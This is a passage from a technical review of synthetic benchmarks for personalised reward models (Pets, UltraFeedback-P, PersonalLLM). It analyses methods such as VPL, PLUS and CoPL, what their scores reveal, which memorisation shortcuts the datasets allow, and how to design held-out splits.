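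The differences between the user-blind scores mean little. Kim and Kim list 400 evaluation samples for Pets, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points at around 60% accuracy (own arithmetic). The drop to 75.33% is much too large for sampling error to explain, since it means about 99 errors in 400 samples, compared with one or two for the smaller Llama model.

### Passing and failing

A perfect score on Pets shows that a method can pass one fact about the user from the context examples to the reward. For VPL, this means the encoder put the fact into the user vector and the decoder used it. The score gives no evidence that the method could infer a more complicated taste, or one the training data did not contain.

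The score on Pets also cannot separate good methods from adequate ones, because so many methods score near the maximum. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, VPL scored 100%, and so did in-context learning, which simply places the user's earlier choices in the reward model's prompt. Their own method, PLUS, scored 99.80%. In PLUS, one language model writes a short summary of the user's preferences, which the reward model receives as input. The two models are trained together so that the summaries include what helps predict the user's choices. Without training the summary writer, accuracy was still 96.20%.

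Failing Pets is more informative than passing it, because its design rules out most of the usual explanations for failure. The text is simple, the labelling rule has no noise, and the context examples plainly reveal the user's group. The result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is therefore surprising. Kim and Kim attribute it to posterior collapse, and report that reversing a user's choices left the user vector unchanged.

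They suggest two general causes of collapse. The feedback may be noisy and ambiguous, which makes it hard to compress into a vector, or the decoder may already get enough information from the prompt and response to predict the label without the vector. Both are plausible for their UltraFeedback-P data, but neither fits Pets well, because the feedback there is clear and a dog sentence and a cat sentence don't reveal which kind of user is choosing.

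The penalty on the user vector is also an unlikely cause. Suppose one number in the vector averages 3 for dog people and −3 for cat people, with the same spread as the fixed bell curve, and every other number matches that curve. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then 3²/2, or 4.5. Kim and Kim give the penalty's weight as 0.000003 in their main text and 0.0001 for Pets in an appendix. Even at the larger weight, the penalty adds only 0.00045 to the loss per prediction, while knowing the group reduces the prediction loss on a contested pair by up to about 0.69, roughly 1,500 times as much (own arithmetic). Using the vector is by far the better solution under the training objective, so the most likely fault is that training failed to find it.

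Kim and Kim's own method supports this reading. It adds a term that trains the encoder to give opposite users opposite vectors, and it changes how the vector is built and used. It scored 100% with the same 8-billion-parameter model, so that model's representation of the sentences did contain the information. It is less certain whether size caused VPL's failure, because the comparison involves only two Llama models.

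The 75.33% score is also odd, because a fully collapsed model should do no better than a user-blind baseline, and this score is more than 14 points above both such baselines. Scores differed by only about 0.63 points between training runs, so it can't be that one run succeeded and the other two collapsed. Perhaps the larger group had at least 75% of the labels and both baselines did badly, or perhaps the vector in the scored runs still carried some information. The paper gives two values for the penalty's weight, so it is unclear whether the collapse analysis and the accuracy table used the same settings.

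### The case for a toy dataset

Poddar and colleagues call Pets a didactic test and use UltraFeedback-P to examine whether VPL works on a larger scale. This is a good defence, because a simple test with known answers can reveal basic failures. A personalised reward model that cannot learn whether someone prefers cats is not ready for harder data. The five uncontested pairs are also useful because they test whether a model preserves the preferences users share while personalising where they differ.

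Pets can also reveal mistakes that a harder dataset would hide. In one example from Nam and colleagues, their untrained summary writer describes a user as preferring short, factual information. This is plainly wrong, because only the animal affects the labels. With UltraFeedback responses, a reader would struggle to tell whether such a description was wrong.

The defence holds when Pets is a check to pass before the real evaluation, but it is weaker when a result on Pets becomes a headline. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves on the Bradley-Terry model by 11–77%. The 77% comes from Pets and mainly reflects how the dataset divides its users. Percentage improvements are unhelpful here because the Bradley-Terry model has no information about the user and is guessing. The scores in their results table, 99.80% for PLUS and 44.15% for Bradley-Terry, would make the improvement 126% (own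 arithmetic).

### Rankings drawn for each user

The smallest fix is to keep the four animals and give each user a ranking drawn at random from all 24 possible rankings. Users then disagree about every pair, and because all rankings are equally likely, the user-blind score falls to 50%. The context examples also matter more. In Pets, a model that learns a user prefers dogs to cats can predict all of that user's other preferences. With random rankings, it knows only that one answer, has a two-in-three chance of being right on each of the four other pairs that include a dog or a cat, and has to guess between birds and rabbits. Its best possible average over the six pairs is 69.4% (own arithmetic), and it needs more context examples to do better.

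Poddar and colleagues did something similar in a robot simulation, where 100 users ranked five places to put a bowl, which allows 120 possible rankings. VPL clearly outperformed the baselines, but the simulation contained no language, and a good result with random rankings doesn't by itself rule out a stored table. With four animals, the table grows from two columns to 24, which is still tiny for a language model. To rule it out, the researcher would need to train on some rankings and test on others, or use a longer list of items. Ten animals have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so almost every new user would have one that the model had never seen.

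### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Random rankings still give each animal a fixed value, regardless of the question, whereas real preferences can depend on the situation. Someone who likes quiet in a small flat but company on long walks might choose a rabbit for the flat and a dog for a farm. If the prompt changes which animal the user prefers, a single ranking per user no longer predicts the labels, and the model has to learn something about the reasons for the user's choices.

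PersonalLLM creates its users by mixing ten reward models, and each prompt has its own responses, so there is no closed list to memorise. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) trained on 100 such users and tested on those users and 20 new ones. Barreto and colleagues took the first two of the eight responses to each prompt and measured accuracy on reward models that had not served as users in training. These are much stronger tests of whether a method can handle an unfamiliar user.

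A failure on Pets has few possible causes, but a failure on PersonalLLM is harder to diagnose because it could come from difficult text, too few context examples or a poor estimate of the user's weights. Varied prompts cannot make up for a lack of varied users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* describes a version of UF-P-2 in which the test prompts are new, but the same two kinds of user appear in training and testing. A model can't solve that dataset with an item ranking, but it still has only one yes-or-no fact to learn about the user.

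### Items the model has not seen

The most direct way to expose a stored ranking is to change the items. Nam and colleagues trained their models only on users who chose between dogs and cats, then tested them on users who chose between birds and rabbits. The context examples showed the new users' choices between birds and rabbits, so they provided the evidence the models needed.

| Method | Dogs and cats, accuracy (%) | Birds and rabbits, accuracy (%) |
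|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 44.15 | 49.50 |
| VPL | 100 | 44.83 |
| In-context learning | 100 | 72.50 |
| PLUS, summary writer untrained | 96.20 | 85.83 |
| PLUS | 99.80 | 93.67 |
| Reward model told the true preference | 100 | 100 |

VPL fell from a perfect score to chance, as one would expect if it had learned only to recognise dog people and cat people. A reward model given the user's preference in words still made no mistakes (last row), so the new sentences were not too hard. Nam and colleagues suggest that the methods that did badly may have memorised particular users' preferences instead of learning how to find out what someone likes.

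The order among the better methods is less certain. With three training runs, the 95% intervals extend about ten points either side of both PLUS scores. These intervals overlap, so the results do not establish that training the summary writer helps. The comparison also favours methods that represent the user in words. A summary that mentions birds helps with a new sentence about birds because the language model has already learned the word, whereas VPL's vector gets its meaning entirely from the training users.

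A model can pass even this test without learning to work out a ranking, by choosing the response that most resembles the user's past choices. A longer chain of new items would make that harder. Suppose the context examples show that a user prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, and the model has to choose between B and D. The user has chosen and rejected each of them once, so counting past choices gives no answer, and the model has to combine the preference for B over C with the preference for C over D.

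## User groups and axes of disagreement

A synthetic benchmark can have many more users than labelling rules. The two-group dataset by Choi and colleagues has 10,000 users but only two labelling rules, each shared by 5,000 users.

Because the users in each group are copies of one another, prediction is easier than the number of users suggests. Each user labels only eight of the 25,993 pairs, about 0.03% of the pool, but the 5,000 members of a group supply 40,000 labels, which cover about 79% of the pool if every user gets a random selection (own arithmetic). A model that sorts users into the right groups can combine all those labels. The method proposed by Choi and colleagues works similarly. It connects users and responses in a graph, so that one user's labels inform predictions for others, and it represents a new user by a weighted average of training users whose predicted choices fit the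 new user's labels. Every new user in this dataset has thousands of exact matches, whereas a real person may differ a good deal from even the most similar training user.

Adding users helps when their preferences aren't already represented in the data. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of users, the bound stays above zero even with infinitely many labels from each user, but it falls to zero as the number of users grows. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a separately sampled user.

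This is a good argument for having many users, but it concerns the population the benchmark draws them from. If that population has two equally common rules, ten random users will include both 99.8% of the time, and another 9,990 users will then add labels but no new rules. If it has 8,192 equally common rules, as the dataset of computed text properties does when likes and dislikes are equally likely, 10,000 random users will still cover only about 70% of them (own arithmetic). A benchmark's description should therefore give the number of distinct rules as well as the number of users.

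### Recognising a known type

Telling K equally likely user groups apart takes log₂ K bits, so two groups take one bit, four take two and 8,192 take 13. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a single binary comparison reveals at most one bit. Eight context examples can therefore distinguish at most 256 groups (own arithmetic).

When the groups are known, inferring a user is a classification problem, and Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. If group k makes up a share π_k of the users, and ℓ₁ to ℓ_n are the labels in a user's context examples, the probability that the user belongs to group k is

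$$P(k \mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{j} P_k(\ell_j)}{\sum_{g} \pi_g \prod_{j} P_g(\ell_j)}$$

where P_k(ℓ_j) is the probability that a member of group k would give that label. The model has to learn one rule per group and check which rule fits. It never has to work out a taste it has not met before. VPL's user vector has 512 numbers in the GPT-2 version, but with two groups the vector only needs to carry a plus or a minus.

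A user's arbitrary ranking of ten items is much harder to infer. There are about 3.6 million such rankings, so identifying one takes 21.8 bits and at least 22 comparisons. Random comparisons are far less efficient than well-chosen ones, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* points out. Even without noise, the ranking is certain only once the user has compared every pair of adjacent items, because no other comparison can settle their order. With randomly drawn pairs, this takes about 127 comparisons on average (own arithmetic).

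### Two groups and only contested pairs

Many researchers keep only contested pairs, because the others don't test personalisation. With two groups, this has a side effect. Write a label as +1 if the user prefers response A and −1 if the user prefers response B, and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the labels that the two groups give to the same pair. In a contested pair the labels differ, and since only two values are possible,

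$$\ell_2 = -\ell_1$$

This holds for every pair that survives the filter, so one group's labels are the exact opposite of the other's.

Poddar and colleagues filtered UF-P-2 in this way, so its honesty user always prefers the less helpful response. A model could therefore predict both users' labels without learning anything about honesty, by choosing the less helpful response for the honesty user and the more helpful response for the other.

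On every such pair, a user-blind model predicts one group's preference correctly and the other's incorrectly. If the two groups supply equal numbers of labels for every pair, its accuracy is exactly 50%, however much it learns from the text. The filter's main benefit is that any score reliably above 50% must come from information about the user.

A model that can read the attributes can easily infer the user's group. If it can identify the more helpful response in a context example, it can assign a user who chose that response to the helpfulness group and a user who chose the other to the honesty group. One noise-free example is enough to do this, so the other seven in UF-P-2 add no information about the group.

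In practice, a model may misread the responses. Let g be the probability that it identifies the group correctly, and a its accuracy on test pairs when it does. If it picks the wrong group, it is right only when it also misreads the test pair. Assuming the two kinds of error are independent, its overall accuracy is

$$g\,a + (1-g)(1-a)$$

If two user groups have opposite preferences, a model that always finds the right group and reads 77.5% of test pairs correctly gets the same score, 77.5%, as one that finds the right group 84.4% of the time and reads 90% of pairs correctly (own arithmetic). The score alone therefore can't show whether a model has trouble identifying users' groups or reading the text. Telling the model each user's group makes the score a direct measure of how accurately it reads the pairs.

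### Noisy labels

Now flip a random 25% of the context labels. A single example points to the right group 75% of the time. With three examples, the best policy is to go with the majority, which is right if at most one label is wrong:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 84.4\%$$

The majority label from five noisy examples is right 89.6% of the time. With eight examples and ties broken by a coin toss, this rises to 92.9% (own arithmetic). Additional context examples are useful when labels are noisy, but only because they measure the same bit again. Each noisy label carries 0.19 bits on average, less than a fifth of the information in a clean label (own arithmetic).

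If 25% of the test labels are also wrong, a model that knows every user's rule scores 75%, and a model that relies on the majority of five context examples scores 69.8% (own arithmetic). A reader who doesn't know the noise rate could easily mistake 75% for a mediocre result.

Flipping every label with the same probability is also a rather crude model of human error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user picks the less preferred response less often as the reward gap grows: 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, 25% at 1.1 and less than 5% at 3 (own arithmetic). Context examples with large gaps are then far more informative than close calls, whereas with uniform flips the size of the gap makes no difference.

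### Partial agreement and mixtures

With four groups, 50% is the wrong baseline for a user-blind model, because the groups cannot all be opposites of one another. In UF-P-4, users still agree on many of the pairs that survive the filter. In a simplified case, if each user independently had an even chance of preferring either response, there would be 16 equally likely patterns of labels. The filter removes the two unanimous patterns, leaving eight in which one user disagrees with the other three and six in which the users split evenly. Any two users then disagree on 57% of the pairs, and a user-blind model that always sides with the majority scores 64.3% when the groups are equally large (own arithmetic). The real dataset's figures will differ because its attribute scores are related to one another and contain ties.

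A context example also narrows down the candidate groups less neatly. An even split leaves two candidates, while a pair with one dissenter leaves either one or three. Removing each user's ties adds a small clue, because a pair in a user's context examples can't be a tie on that user's attribute. This may rule out a group before the model uses the label.

With either two groups or four, a new user matches users in the training data. If preferences are continuous mixtures, a new user may not match any of them. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, B scores 1 and 5, and C scores 4 and 4. The helpfulness user prefers A to C and C to B, while the honesty user prefers B to C and C to A. A new user who weights the attributes equally prefers C, with a reward of 4, to A and B, which each get 3. A model that can only choose between the helpfulness user's rule and the honesty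 user's rule will get one of the new user's comparisons with C right and the other wrong, whichever rule it picks.

The choices also limit the possible values of w, the weight the new user puts on helpfulness, with 1 − w on honesty. The user prefers A to C only when w is above 0.75, and B to C only when w is below 0.25, so choosing C both times puts w between 0.25 and 0.75 (own arithmetic). Pairs with other trade-offs would narrow the range further, so more context examples add information even without noise.

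Some methods are designed for users of this kind. Barreto and colleagues learn a set of features shared by all users, then freeze them and fit only the weights for each new user. Chen and colleagues do something similar with prototypes. Their paper separates accuracy on new pairs from users in the training data from accuracy on users who aren't in it. This distinction matters much less if every user matches a prototype exactly, because a new user is then a copy of one in the training data.

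Drawing users from a continuous distribution doesn't guarantee variety. In PersonalLLM, for example, users form clusters at the lowest setting. A more direct check is to find the training user whose labelling rule is most similar to each test user's, and count how often the two disagree on the test pairs. If they almost never disagree, the model can succeed by matching each test user to a training user.

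### One axis or several

The number of groups and the number of axes are separate choices. Four groups could differ only in preferred answer length, or they could combine two preferences about length with two about tone. A model can handle the first case by placing each user on a single scale, but in the second it has to track two preferences that may be unrelated.

Whether an axis has opposed poles also matters. Users in UltraFeedback-P care about different attributes, but none dislikes honesty, for example, so they disagree only when attributes conflict. The style axes used by Ghate and colleagues and the text properties used by Barreto and colleagues do have opposed poles. When the poles are equally common among users, every pair that differs on that axis alone is contested and a user-blind model scores 50%, so no filter is needed. However, this approach only suits properties that a reasonable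 person could want less of. A benchmark in which half the users prefer false answers would be balanced, but training a reward model on it would make little sense.

Axes can be correlated across responses. When one judge scores the same response for helpfulness and honesty, a good overall impression may raise both scores. The table assumes that the differences between two responses on these attributes follow a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero. The share of contested pairs is then arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the differences (own arithmetic).

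| Correlation between the two differences | Contested pairs | Average score gap in contested pairs, compared with all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 35% |

A strong correlation between the two scores leaves few contested pairs, and the gaps in those pairs are small, so a small error by the judge is more likely to reverse a label. UF-P-2 kept about 6% of its original pairs. That percentage can't be converted into a correlation because some of the missing pairs were ties, but one would expect it if the two scores usually rise and fall together. Using separate judges would help, as would writing new responses in which each attribute varies independently.

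Axes can also be correlated across users. Ghate and colleagues classed 41.0% of World Values Survey respondents as traditional and survival-oriented, 29.0% as secular and self-expressive, 17.2% as secular and survival-oriented, and 12.8% as traditional and self-expressive. A model told whether a person was traditional or secular could predict the other axis correctly 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it always predicted survival (own arithmetic).

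A benchmark that reproduces this pattern is more realistic, and is probably the right choice for a reward model meant for the general population. But a model could then predict a user's second preference from the first, without finding any evidence of it in the context examples. Combining the axes independently prevents this, although it makes rare kinds of people as common as typical ones. Independent axes are better for testing whether a model can infer preferences.

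A user's priorities can also change with the prompt, and one version of Chen and colleagues' model lets each user's ideal point change with it. If users want either short or long answers to factual questions, and either short or long answers to requests for advice, the single axis of length gives four kinds of user. If the two preferences vary independently, context examples about facts give no information about the advice preference. With ten kinds of prompt there would be 1,024 kinds of user and ten bits to infer (own arithmetic), which is too many for eight examples. A sensible design would relate the preferences across prompts, so that the model could use evidence from one kind of question to infer preferences on others.

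### Holding out combinations

New users are a weak test if their labelling rules are already in the training data. Holding out a combination of familiar preferences is a harder test. For example, using two style axes from Ghate and colleagues, verbose against concise and warm against cold, the training data could include every combination except concise and cold. Half of the test pairs would differ only in length and half only in warmth.

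The table compares two idealised models that make no reading errors. One stores the three training rules and picks the closest for each new user. The other has learned length and warmth as separate preferences (own arithmetic).

| New users in the test | Rule appears in training | Accuracy with stored rules | Accuracy with separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose and warm | Yes | 100% | 100% |
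| Verbose and cold | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Concise and warm | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Concise and cold | No | 50% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the users are new and the models are indistinguishable. Only the fourth row shows that one of the models can't combine a preference for concise answers with a preference for cold ones. Both preferences appear in training, so an unfamiliar attribute can't explain the failure.

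In this small design, every training user who likes concise answers also likes warm ones. If a new user's context examples show only a preference for concise answers, even a good model will guess that the user prefers warm ones too. The context examples therefore need to cover both axes.

Using all four of the paper's style axes reduces this problem. A researcher could train on the eight profiles that contain an even number of the preferences verbose, hard to read, confident and warm, and test on the eight that contain an odd number. In the training data, any two of a user's preferences would then give no clue to a third. Three would determine the fourth, but that is a complicated pattern for a model to pick up by accident. The stored-rule model does better with this design, because every test profile differs from its closest training profile on only one axis. If the pairs vary one axis at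 a time, it scores 75% (own arithmetic). A researcher should calculate this figure for each design and use it as the baseline, since beating 50% would prove very little.

### What binary choices cannot reveal

So far, the model has had labels grouped by user. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider what can be learned when each user supplies only one label. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.) They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, with weights β that vary from person to person. They ask whether the choices of an unlimited number of users would reveal how β is distributed in the population.

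With two responses per choice, they do not. Suppose half the users have weights β and the other half have −β. On any pair, if the reward gap is d for one half, it is −d for the other. The share of all users who prefer the first response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If two balanced groups have opposite preferences on every pair, their pooled labels split 50/50. Users who are all indifferent would produce the same split, and so would two balanced groups that disagree about something else, so adding more users won't distinguish these populations. The filter in UF-P-2 creates this kind of opposition. If its two groups were balanced and the user identifiers were deleted, the labels would contain no information about what either group wants.

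A third response can break the tie. For example, a prompt might have a short, a medium and a long answer. Users who like length give them rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and users who like brevity give them 2, 0 and −2. The table shows how often each answer would be the favourite under the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula (own arithmetic).

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
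| Half like brevity, half like length | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody has a preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two populations look the same in pairwise comparisons. When there are three options, few people in the divided population choose the medium answer, which reveals the division.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from econometrics showing that, under certain conditions, choices among three or more options reveal the whole distribution of β. Users only need to name their favourite option. The distribution must not have extremely heavy tails, a condition most common distributions meet. The features of the responses must be able to vary freely in every direction around zero, and users' tastes must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

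Four animals cannot supply the freely varying features that these conditions require. Randomly matching prompts to personas, as PERSONA does, satisfies the independence condition. UF-P-4 breaks it by removing each user's ties, because what a user sees then depends on that user's taste. The theorem also assumes linear rewards, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

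A second result suggests that the problem with pairs extends beyond their formula. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's rewards for a set of items follow a joint bell curve. They prove that pairwise choice frequencies can't determine how the rewards are correlated, while best-of-three choices can. For example, if all items have the same average reward, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are. Personalisation depends on these correlations because they show whether someone who likes one response will probably like another.

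The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once between two or three short phrases. Their method estimates the groups and trains a language model for each one. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposite personalities, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples, so each figure has a standard error of about three points. A choice among three options can also carry up to 1.58 bits instead of one (own arithmetic), so some of the gain may reflect more information per user. Models trained on the true groups, with much more data, reached between 71% and 77%.

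Chidambaram and colleagues show that binary choices can be enough if each user makes many varied ones, even though their paper's subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". The number of choices needed grows with the number of weights in the reward model. A user with 13 unrelated weights needs at least 13 suitably varied comparisons, and determining the weights exactly also requires knowing how often the user would make each choice, which a single noisy label doesn't show. When users belong to one of two known groups, a few binary labels per user are plenty. The result is therefore a serious objection to collecting one binary label from each of many users and expecting to recover their individual tastes, but not to UF-P-2, where the model sees eight labels from the same user.

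This is consistent with the calculation by Barreto and colleagues, which favoured one label per user, because their limit applies to the difference between training error and error in the population. That difference can be small even for a model that learns nothing about its users, since its error can be equally high in both. Having many users makes the measurement of error more reliable, but the model needs several linked labels from each user to personalise.

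Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a further reason to keep each user's labels linked. When anonymous users split evenly on a pair, they may be choosing at random, they may form two stable camps, or the interface may have forced them to choose when the pair was a tie. Asking the same people twice separates stable disagreement from random choice. In two equal camps without noise, two different people disagree half the time, but nobody changes their answer. If each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, two different people still disagree 50% of the time, and one person's two answers differ 37.5% of the time (own arithmetic). Letting people decline to choose reveals the ties.

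Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on data simulated from their own model, and their guarantees require very many labels. To classify the disagreement on each of 100 pairs correctly with 95% confidence, when the true values are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, their formula requires about 30,000 repeated answers per pair, plus about 120,000 single answers (own calculation). The formula is conservative, and their simulations used far fewer labels, but most human studies could not collect this many.

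The extra labels take almost no extra work to produce for invented users. A program can have each user label the same pair twice, record ties, and choose a favourite from three responses as easily as from two. PersonalLLM already has eight scored responses to every prompt, so researchers could add best-of-three choices to it without generating new text.

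## Context examples and data splits

A personalised reward model learns about a user only from the context examples, so those examples largely determine how hard the task is. If every user answers the same few questions, or if every question separates the user groups cleanly, a model can identify the user without understanding the responses. The split between training and test data also matters because it determines which memorised facts are still useful in the test.

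### The fixed survey in UltraFeedback-P

Poddar and colleagues drew the context examples for every prediction on UltraFeedback-P from a fixed survey set, sampled at random from the dataset. The set has 100 pairs in the GPT-2 experiments and 16 in the Llama-2 experiments. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight pairs from 100, so two predictions almost never share the same eight, but individual pairs recur often. If all of the roughly 4,000 pairs in UF-P-2 were used for training, each survey pair would appear in the context about 640 times per pass with GPT-2 and 4,000 times with Llama-2 (own arithmetic). The researchers also describe making four or eight copies of each training example with different context examples, which would multiply these figures.

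This repetition allows a shortcut. The two users in UF-P-2 disagree on every pair, so a user's choice on any survey pair reveals their group. In the earlier example about cooked rice, the helpfulness user picks the firm answer with storage tips and the honesty user picks the one with a caveat that advice varies. An encoder can learn which group each choice indicates, for this and every other survey pair, without assessing whether a response is helpful or honest.

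Such a key is easy to learn. Poddar and colleagues computed the numerical representation of each response once and froze it, so a survey pair is identical every time it appears. Their released scripts use the basic version of GPT-2, which represents a text with 768 numbers. With that many numbers per response, even a simple weighted sum can sort 100 typical pairs into two classes in any way. The encoder could therefore learn the key even if answers had been matched to groups at random (own calculation).

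The reward decoder's task is harder because it must score responses from outside the survey. A good result on UF-P-2 therefore shows that the model can predict a known group's choices on new text, but not how the encoder found the group. A rough calculation suggests that the score isn't enough to determine this.

In a side experiment by Poddar and colleagues on UF-P-4 data with only the honesty user, an ordinary reward model was 77.04% accurate. Suppose a model classifies any single pair in UF-P-2 with 77% accuracy. A perfect scoring key for the survey would always give it the right group, so its overall accuracy would also be 77%. If it instead had to infer the group from the eight context examples, with the same accuracy on each and independent errors, it would find the right group 94.6% of the time and score 74.1% overall (own arithmetic). VPL scored 74.75% with GPT-2, with a standard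 deviation of about two points across three runs. This result is too imprecise to distinguish between the two explanations, especially as the 77% comes from a different selection of pairs.

### The case for a questionnaire

Poddar and colleagues compare the survey set to a known list of questions, and each new chatbot user would answer between two and eight of them. This is a reasonable defence. A company could run such a questionnaire without caring whether the encoder understood the questions, just as psychologists score personality tests with a fixed key.

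In that setting, UF-P-2 tests whether a model can learn what each answer indicates and apply this to unfamiliar prompts. It doesn't test whether the model could learn about someone from ordinary conversation, where the prompts and responses are new. It also doesn't show what would happen if the company replaced a question, since a memorised key has no entry for the replacement. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the first limit and list preferences from natural conversation as future work.

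A questionnaire also lets the designer choose good questions. In robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues selected the questions whose answers would be most informative about the user, and needed only half as many to match the performance of random questions. They make the selection once, after training, and every new user gets the same short list. Selecting questions can improve little on UF-P-2, because every pair already separates the two groups.

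### Selected contexts in Pets

In the full version of Pets, only one of the six animal pairs is contested, so most randomly chosen examples would reveal nothing about the user. If a researcher draws n context examples uniformly, the chance that at least one compares dogs with cats is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

When none does, even an ideal model has to guess the user's group. The table shows the best average accuracy it could reach with two groups of equal size (calculated for this report).

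| Context examples | Chance of at least one contested pair | Best accuracy, dogs and cats | Best accuracy, all six animal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 58.3% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 71.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 75.9% | 96.0% |

Uneven groups would help the model guess, but not enough to explain VPL's 100% score. With a 70/30 split and four context examples, the highest possible score on all six animal pairs is 97.6% (own arithmetic), so the examples must have been selected.

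Poddar and colleagues confirm this in the paper's appendix. In the main text they mention only a random sample of one to four other choices by the same user. In the appendix they specify that the sample contains only comparisons of dogs with cats, which they say clearly express the user's group. They disclose the selection, but someone who read only the main text would think the task was much harder.

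Selection also means that the benchmark doesn't test a skill a deployed model would need. Real users give many answers that nearly everyone would give, and a good model should remain uncertain about a user's preferences after seeing them. Pets never includes such answers, but one of the paper's robot simulations does. In it, a robot tidies a kitchen for users who sort objects by material or by function, and some objects belong in the same place either way. VPL became more accurate as it asked about more objects, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to the greater chance of asking a useful question.

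### Few labels, unevenly spread

Choi and colleagues object that a small predefined pool limits what the model can learn about users. Their version of UltraFeedback-P has a survey set of 25,993 pairs. Each user labels 8 pairs in the two-group variants and 16 in the four-group variants, either exactly or on average. Where the number is an average, each user's count is drawn at random from 1 to 15 or from 1 to 31, respectively. With 10,000 users, each survey pair receives an average of about three labels in the two-group variants and six in the four-group variants (own arithmetic), so a scoring key is much harder to build than in the original.

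All test pairs come from outside the survey set. The table gives percentage accuracy for users who appeared in training, using Gemma-2B, the smaller of the study's two language models. CoPL is Choi and colleagues' graph-based method, and the last row gives results for reward models trained separately for each true group.

| Method | Two groups, exactly 8 labels | Two groups, 8 on average | Four groups, exactly 16 labels | Four groups, 16 on average |
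|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind baseline | 61.82 | 61.82 | 56.15 | 56.15 |
| VPL | 61.11 | 61.86 | 56.04 | 56.77 |
| CoPL | 63.81 | 63.45 | 62.57 | 62.08 |
| One model per true group | 64.53 | 64.53 | 61.52 | 61.52 |

The uneven spread of labels made little difference. In the two-group case, this is because one correctly read contested pair, on which the groups disagree, is enough to identify a user's group, and most users have at least one. Choi and colleagues also kept many pairs on which the two groups agree. In the variant with exactly eight labels, the user-blind baseline scored 74.52% on those pairs and 49.86% on contested ones, which implies that about half of the test pairs were contested. If the survey has the same mix, only 0.3% of users with eight labels have no contested pair, compared with 6.3% when users have between 1 and 15 labels (own arithmetic), so the uneven variant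 is barely harder for an ideal model.

In the uneven variants, the number of labels varies among training users but not among new users, for whom the variation would matter most. Choi and colleagues tested 100 new users and gave each exactly 8 or 16 labels. In a separate analysis that varied the number of labels from new users, accuracy generally rose with more labels, and Choi and colleagues judged 8 to be sufficient in practice. A stricter test would report accuracy separately for new users with one label, two labels and so on, because a person who has just opened an account has very few.

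VPL scored 50.26% on the contested pairs, no better than guessing. The large survey set may be part of the reason, but other things also changed from the original experiment. The language model is different, each user labels far fewer pairs, and half of the labels carry no information about the group.

CoPL does better, but it doesn't use the text of the responses to infer a user's preferences. It assigns random numbers to each user and response in a graph, then adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded choices. It uses the text only later, when it trains a language model to score responses for the users in the graph. A new user must also label survey pairs, because CoPL places them in the graph by finding training users who preferred the same responses. The survey is still fixed, though it has grown from 100 pairs to 25,993.

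### What to hold out

Choi and colleagues measured how well CoPL's graph predicts labels within the survey. They hid some of the training users' labels but kept other labels for the same responses. In the variants with exact numbers of labels, the graph alone correctly predicted 84.84% of the hidden labels with two groups and 90.01% with four. On pairs from outside the survey, the full system with its language model scored 63.81% with two groups and 62.57% with four. Most of the difference probably comes from access to other people's choices about the same text, so a paper that reported only the first kind of test would greatly overstate accuracy on new pairs.

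There are several ways to hold out data, and each blocks a different shortcut. In the table, a "user type" means a labelling rule, which many users may share.

| Held out of training | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Storing the label of each pair | Working out the label from other pairs that contain the same responses |
| Responses | Storing a score for each response | Recognising a familiar item or a reworded copy |
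| Prompts | Combining stored judgements about answers to the same prompt | Applying an item ranking that holds for every prompt |
| Items | Using a stored ranking of those items | Choosing whatever most resembles the user's past choices |
| Users | Storing preferences under a user's identifier | Matching the new user to an identical training user |
| User types | Matching the new user to an identical training user | Relying on preferences that all types share, or on the closest known type |

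Holding out random pairs is the weakest option. Suppose each prompt has four responses, a user has ranked them without ties, and a random fifth of the pairs goes into the test set. For about 36% of the test pairs, the same user's training labels imply the answer (own arithmetic). For example, if the user preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer a preference for A over C without using the responses' text. Holding out whole prompts prevents this, provided that the same responses don't appear under other prompts. Pets has only one prompt, so this is impossible there, but a researcher can still reserve some of the 400 sentences for testing.

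The survey needs its own split. A researcher could train with one set of context pairs and test with another, which would make a memorised key useless. Holding out users doesn't achieve this, because the key works equally well for a new user who answers the same questions. Holding out user types makes the key less useful, but a model could still use it to find the closest known type.

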